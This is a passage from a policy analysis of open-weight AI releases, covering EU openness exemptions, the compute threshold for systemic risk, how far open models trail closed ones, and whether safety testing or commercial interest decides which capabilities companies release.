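[*εω* + *δ*(1 − *ω*)]*α*₁ − *α*₀*ω* − *cα*₁(1 − *ω*),

minus *p* if *ω* is below *θ*. The first term is income. A closed model earns the developer a share *δ* of the revenue, while an open one earns it only a reputation worth *ε*. The second term is the cost of preparing an open release, and the third is the cost of hosting, which falls as users take over the running of the model. Adapting a more open model is cheaper, so the second company improves it more:

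*α*₁ = *α*₀ + *ω*[1 − *δ*(1 − *ω*) − *cω*]/2.

The table applies these formulas to a weak model of quality 0.1 and a strong one of quality 1. As in some of the paper's illustrations, *ε* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.01. In this example, the companies also split the revenue equally, and the penalty is 0.4. A lenient regulator sets the threshold at 0.3 and a strict one at 0.6.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
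|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit if it stays closed and pays the penalty | −0.35 | 0.09 |
| Profit if it meets the lenient definition | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Profit if it meets the strict definition | 0.03 | −0.28 |
| Openness under the lenient definition | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Openness under the strict definition | 0.6 | 0 |

The strict definition doubles the weak model's openness and raises the quality of the adapted model from 0.20 to 0.34. The developer can't afford the penalty, so it meets whichever definition the regulator chooses. The strong model's developer would lose so much income by meeting the strict definition that it closes the model and pays the penalty instead. The second company then can't improve the model at all. If the penalty were 0.5, the strong model's developer would lose money either way and withdraw the model from the market.

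Without regulation, both developers would keep their models closed. In the full version, the companies also renegotiate how they divide revenue when the rules change. Qiu and colleagues find that, for weak models, some combinations of threshold and penalty then leave both companies better off than they would be without regulation. With stronger models, a rule that increases openness usually helps the second company at the developer's expense.

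This theory suggests that the EU exemption has little influence on the releases that matter most for safety. Providing documentation and appointing a representative probably cost little compared with the income from a leading model, and models above the systemic-risk threshold are not exempt. The incentive should be strongest for small developers with modest models. The theory also simplifies the law by putting openness on a single scale. Under the guidelines, a licence must grant all four rights, so a developer cannot make up for restricting users by publishing better documentation.

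Qiu and colleagues generally treat openness and performance as beneficial, but they acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety risks, so more openness in the table isn't necessarily a better result.

### Rewarding openness and regulating capability

Any legal benefit for openness gives companies a reason to call their models open. The guidelines limit this by specifying which licences don't qualify. A company whose licence sets a user threshold, for example, can't claim the exemption just because people can download the model. The standard is still lower than the Open Source Initiative's, because developers don't have to publish their training code and only have to summarise their training data.

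The systemic-risk rules avoid this problem, because a company can't escape them by changing its licence or its explanation for the release. A chip seller, a start-up that needs publicity and a company that believes in openness all have to assess the same risks. This is sound, since a company's motive is a poor guide to how much harm its model could do.

The Act defines capability relative to the best models, and the European Commission expects the required level to rise over time. If an open model is over the computing threshold but well behind the best models, its developer could argue that the model no longer belongs in the strictest class. That argument might succeed even if the model were better at hacking than any that existed when the Act became law. Defining the class by a fixed level of dangerous capability would prevent this.

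### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

The obvious objection to the threshold is that training compute, the amount of computing used to train a model, is a poor guide to the harm the model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash uses at most 16 billion weights per token, so by the rule of thumb it would need more than 100 trillion tokens of training to reach 10²⁵ operations. Yet attackers using ARTEX mostly chose models from DeepSeek's Flash line. Distillation makes training compute an even less reliable measure, because a small model can gain abilities from a large one whose training doesn't count toward the small model's total.

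Two models trained with about the same amount of computing can also differ greatly in danger, for example if one developer filters hazardous biology out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. A model built only for a narrow scientific task may fall outside the general-purpose rules, however much computing it used and however dangerous the task.

The threshold can cover too many models as well as too few. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it.

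The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for capability, but defends using it because developers can estimate it fairly easily before they train a model. An early estimate is most useful for open-weight models. Testing the finished model measures danger better, but if regulators learn of the model only after its release, the result comes too late to keep the weights private. Exceeding the threshold also creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can contest, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

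This is a good argument for using compute to decide which models to examine first, but a weaker one for the current threshold, because it depends on the Commission correcting the mistakes. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, and a review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But the Commission gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which it would need to identify dangerous models that use less compute.

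## Which capabilities are released and whether risk assessments decide it

Outside the EU, companies mostly decide for themselves what to release. Two simple hypotheses make different predictions about what they will do.

If commercial interests decide which capabilities are released, companies will release only those they don't sell. They will also open their models while they trail competitors and stop once they lead. Consistent with this, Habibi found that a developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open a model that beat the best open one by 10 points.

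If companies base release decisions on risk, they withhold dangerous capabilities, including those with no commercial value. They finish testing before they commit to a release date, and they treat two equally dangerous models alike even if one is worth far more. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes such a policy, under which a developer could openly release a model only after showing that the release was safe enough.

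Most companies probably consider both, so the interesting cases are those where money and safety point in different directions.

### Why a closed flagship proves little

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all keep their most capable models closed. Customers pay the most for these models and attackers would gain the most from them, so a company would keep them closed whether it was protecting revenue or preventing misuse.

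Suppose a purely commercial company would keep its best model closed nine times out of ten, and a purely cautious one eight times out of ten. Seeing a company keep its best model closed then raises the odds that its motive is commercial by a factor of only 9/8, or 1.125. Now suppose the closed model is excellent at bookkeeping but no help to criminals. The commercial company would still keep it closed nine times out of ten, but the cautious one perhaps only once, so the odds rise by a factor of nine. Withholding something dangerous that the company could never have sold is equally strong evidence that its motive is concern about risk.

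If a company releases one of two similar models openly and sells the other, the reason is more likely to be commercial than a difference in risk. Risk assessments are also less likely to decide a release when the company announces the date before testing, because it then has little room to change its plans if the results are bad.

The table applies these tests to the companies examined so far.

| Company | Sells | Opened | Held back | Published tests for severe misuse | Better fit |
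|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023–2025 | Advertising | Llama | One size of Llama 2, for lack of time to test it; Llama 4 Behemoth | Trials of hacking and attack planning, with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 | Either |
| Meta, spring 2026 | Advertising | Nothing | Muse Spark | Detailed report in April, before Meta called the model unsuitable for open release | Risk, though commerce also fits |
| Meta, autumn 2026 | Advertising, access to models | Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder | Summary with the weights of Muse Spark Open, full report to follow | Commerce, weakly |
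| Nvidia | Chips | Nemotron, with code and most data | Chip designs | No worst-case test known | Commerce |
| Amazon | Cloud computing | Ergo | Nova Premier, Ergo Turbo | For Nova Premier; none known for Ergo | Commerce |
| Alibaba | Cloud computing, retail | Many Qwen models | Qwen3-Max | None known | Commerce |
| DeepSeek | Access to models | Its best models | No main model | None known for V4 | Neither |
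| Moonshot, K3 | Access to models | Its best model, 11 days after launch | Nothing | British and American government tests, four days before the weights | Neither |
| Moonshot, K3.1 Pro | Access to models | Its best model, 12 days after launch | Some hacking ability | Its own hacking test, at launch in October 2026 | Risk, for the cuts |
| OpenAI | Access to closed models | gpt-oss | GPT-5 | Worst-case study, August 2025 | Either |

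Alibaba released one model openly and sold another with a similar capability score only as a paid service. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks, the open Qwen3-235B from July 2025 scored 145.8 and the paid Qwen3-Max from that September scored 144.9. If danger roughly follows general capability, Alibaba had no safety reason to treat them differently. The estimate for Qwen3-Max is uncertain, though, with a range of about 140 to 159, so the model may have been more capable than its score suggests.

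The same index shows how much capability OpenAI withheld from its open release. The open gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, slightly less than o3-mini, a closed model from six months earlier. OpenAI's closed GPT-5, launched two days after gpt-oss, scored 150. A company would want a gap like that whether it was protecting its sales or worried about misuse.

Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, when the highest-scoring open model in the table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. Releasing Muse Spark's weights that spring would have made it the most capable open model on the index. Meta had a documented safety reason not to release them, but a release would also have given away its lead over the best open model.

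Neither hypothesis fits DeepSeek and Moonshot well. They give away the product they sell, which the simple commercial hypothesis doesn't predict, and they have published little that would let anyone check whether a test could have stopped a release. Belief in openness, publicity and foreign customers' distrust of Chinese servers explain their decisions better. When risk does seem to have shaped a decision, the company lost little by acting on it. Meta withheld the weights of a model it was about to start charging for, and Moonshot's cuts left K3.1 Pro's general programming ability intact. In no case did a test clearly stop a release on which a company's income depended.

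### How far open models trail

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models range from about two months to ten, mostly because people measure it differently.

| Source | Basis | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months for the best open model, 6 for the best American one |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
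| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far behind each open model was when its weights came out by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so it had reached 93 days by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release. Earlier releases show no steady trend. The largest Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

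Epoch AI averaged the gap between open and closed models over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, not only release days. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the closed one. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

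METR estimates how long a task AI models can handle, measured by the time a person would need. Mozilla fitted trends to these estimates and found that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task about half the time, the best open one can manage a task of about seven hours equally often.

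Mozilla also found that the length of tasks open models could complete was doubling faster than for closed models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This projection is tentative, because it relies on what Mozilla calls a simplified reproduction of METR's method and a strong new closed model can easily change the trend. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, scored 368 on the index Raschka used, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas only 14 points separated Kimi from Ergo.

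The smaller estimates probably understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on eight private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, and nine public ones, and found that open models did much worse on the private tests. Epoch AI notes the same pattern and suggests that developers of open models work harder to raise their scores on public tests. Epoch AI and Raschka also note that companies may have better models that they haven't released. Defenders with early access to such models have a longer head start than the table shows.

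The gap also depends on the task. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 came first in a public ranking for building websites. On professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which implies that graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time.

There is little sign that open models lag further in dangerous subjects than in harmless ones, which we would expect if their developers were systematically withholding dangerous abilities. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in hacking and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. The lag in hacking therefore looks like a general lag in ability rather than the result of caution, though the comparison is rough because the tests differ, and it does not cover biology.

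### What a few months of delay achieve

A company that opens only its older or weaker models delays the spread of dangerous abilities but doesn't limit how dangerous its open models can become, because it can release a better one each time its best model improves. If today's closed models can find serious flaws in widely used software, an open model will probably be able to do so within a year, even if every company follows this policy.

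The delay can still be valuable. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and defenders using it fix 150 a month. After three months 550 remain, and after six months only 100, so releasing an equally capable open model after three months would do much more damage than releasing it after six. A few months help much less in biology, where defences such as vaccines take years. A company that decided by risk would therefore choose different delays for different dangers, and might never release the weights of a model with certain abilities in biology, whereas a company that releases each model's weights once it has replaced the model gives every capability the same delay.

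Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 nine weeks after promising to do so. That is a short time for an organisation that needs to test and install security updates on thousands of machines.

How much time defenders have also depends on the most capable developer willing to release its weights, not on the average one. If Moonshot releases a model two months behind the best, defenders gain little from Amazon's model being six months behind.

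The largest models are harder for attackers to run, but this protection doesn't last. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less before.

### What developers test and publish

Nobody seems to have systematically counted how many open-weight releases come with dangerous-capability evaluations. The closest substitute is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026 and asked seven experts to grade them.

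Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta got a D+ and xAI got a D−. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, all known for their open-weight models, each got an F.

The index also lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having published tests of their leading models for biological and chemical risks. All five were keeping those models closed at the time. The index mentions no such tests for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3, and gives no details for Z.ai's GLM-5.

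If risk assessments decided what companies release, open-weight models should get the most thorough tests, because nobody can withdraw the weights after release. The index suggests the opposite. But the companies differ in size, nationality and the laws they face, and any of these differences could explain part of the pattern. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor safety work from poor disclosure. Of the four companies with an F, only Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire. The index also predates Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open and Ergo.

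Releases outside the index show the same pattern. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight releases between January 2025 and August 2026, nine from Chinese companies and one, gpt-oss, from OpenAI. Of these developers, only OpenAI is known to have published a study in which it trained its own model for harm before release. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most current evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models, so they can't establish marginal risk.

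The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The companies appear to be putting commercial interests ahead of caution, though pausing alone prevents less harm if a rival is about to release the same capability.

Apertus, a public Swiss project with little to sell, publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers made a version of each candidate model with its refusals removed, tested what that version could do, and gave outside evaluators access to it. A single severe and likely risk could block the release, even if the model did well otherwise.

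The Apertus developers measured risk with a standard set of questions about dangerous knowledge, but did not try to lower the model's score, because that knowledge overlaps with general ability. They had no customers to lose, so a company's reluctance to remove such knowledge doesn't show that it cares only about profit.

### Capabilities withheld by type

The clearest evidence for risk comes from companies that withheld a particular ability while releasing or selling the rest.

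In an early example from 2019, OpenAI published smaller versions of GPT-2 but held back the largest for about nine months, saying that people might use it to produce misleading text. OpenAI had no AI product to protect at the time, so fear of losing sales cannot explain the decision, though critics suspected that it wanted publicity. OpenAI acted on a general worry rather than a test the model had failed, and it released the full model after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

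In 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, a model that could copy a person's voice from a short recording, but withheld the model and its code because of possible misuse. About a month later it released Llama 2. Meta sold neither voice models nor language models, so under the commercial hypothesis it should have been willing to release both. The difference in danger explains its choice better, though Meta may also have feared a scandal over faked voices, which would have been a commercial reason for caution.

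OpenAI made a similar distinction inside a paid product. In 2024 it described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a person's voice from 15 seconds of speech. OpenAI sold a few preset voices based on it but let only a small group of partners imitate real people. Other companies were already selling voice imitation, so OpenAI was giving up income.

Concern about risk has limited the release of image generation in some cases but not others. In 2024 Meta released Chameleon, a model that could read text and images, but withheld its ability to generate images because of the remaining risks. Within about a month, a research project called Anole restored this ability by training the model on roughly 6,000 images. Meta's caution seems to have been genuine, but it did not work because the released weights still contained most of what the model needed to generate images. Other companies never tried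 to withhold image generation. Black Forest Labs, a German start-up, gave away capable image models from 2024 and charged for access to its best one. Kapoor and colleagues found that fake intimate images are among the best-documented harms from open models, so an industry that decided by risk should have been especially careful with image generation.

Anthropic, like Moonshot, has tried to reduce a model's hacking ability. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company experimented with selectively weakening hacking ability while training Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model. Opus 4.7 ended up about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, so at most the attempt prevented an increase.

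In April 2026 Anthropic also declined to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and some runs that produced working attacks cost less than $50. Under the commercial hypothesis, Anthropic should have sold its best model to anyone who would pay, but it waited about two months and then released Fable 5, a successor with stronger safeguards. A shortage of computing power could also have made a limited release attractive, and stories about a model too dangerous to sell are good advertising. Even so, this is one of the stronger cases for risk deciding a release, because the company gave up sales of the product it depends on for income.

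Governments can delay a closed release too. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess it. OpenAI launched it publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. Moonshot, by contrast, released the weights of Kimi K3 on schedule later that month.

### Missing cancellations

Any count of releases that companies changed for safety is incomplete, because companies rarely announce that they have cancelled a model nobody knew about. Suppose a company considers 20 models for open release and four fail a safety test. It had publicly promised only one of those four, so it drops the other three without an announcement. Outsiders see 16 releases and one cancellation, and conclude that about 6% of the models failed rather than 20%. Public records may therefore make risk assessments look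 less influential than they are.

Companies also have incentives to overstate the role of safety in their release decisions. A company whose model is late because it performs badly would rather blame extra safety work, and one that withholds a model for commercial reasons can say that the model is too powerful to release. This makes the delays to gpt-oss and Muse Spark Open hard to interpret.

Meta's board or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could publish how many models it reviewed for open release each year, how many failed, and what happened to the ones that failed. This would partly settle whether risk assessments decide what is released, and it would not require naming the models or describing the dangers in detail.
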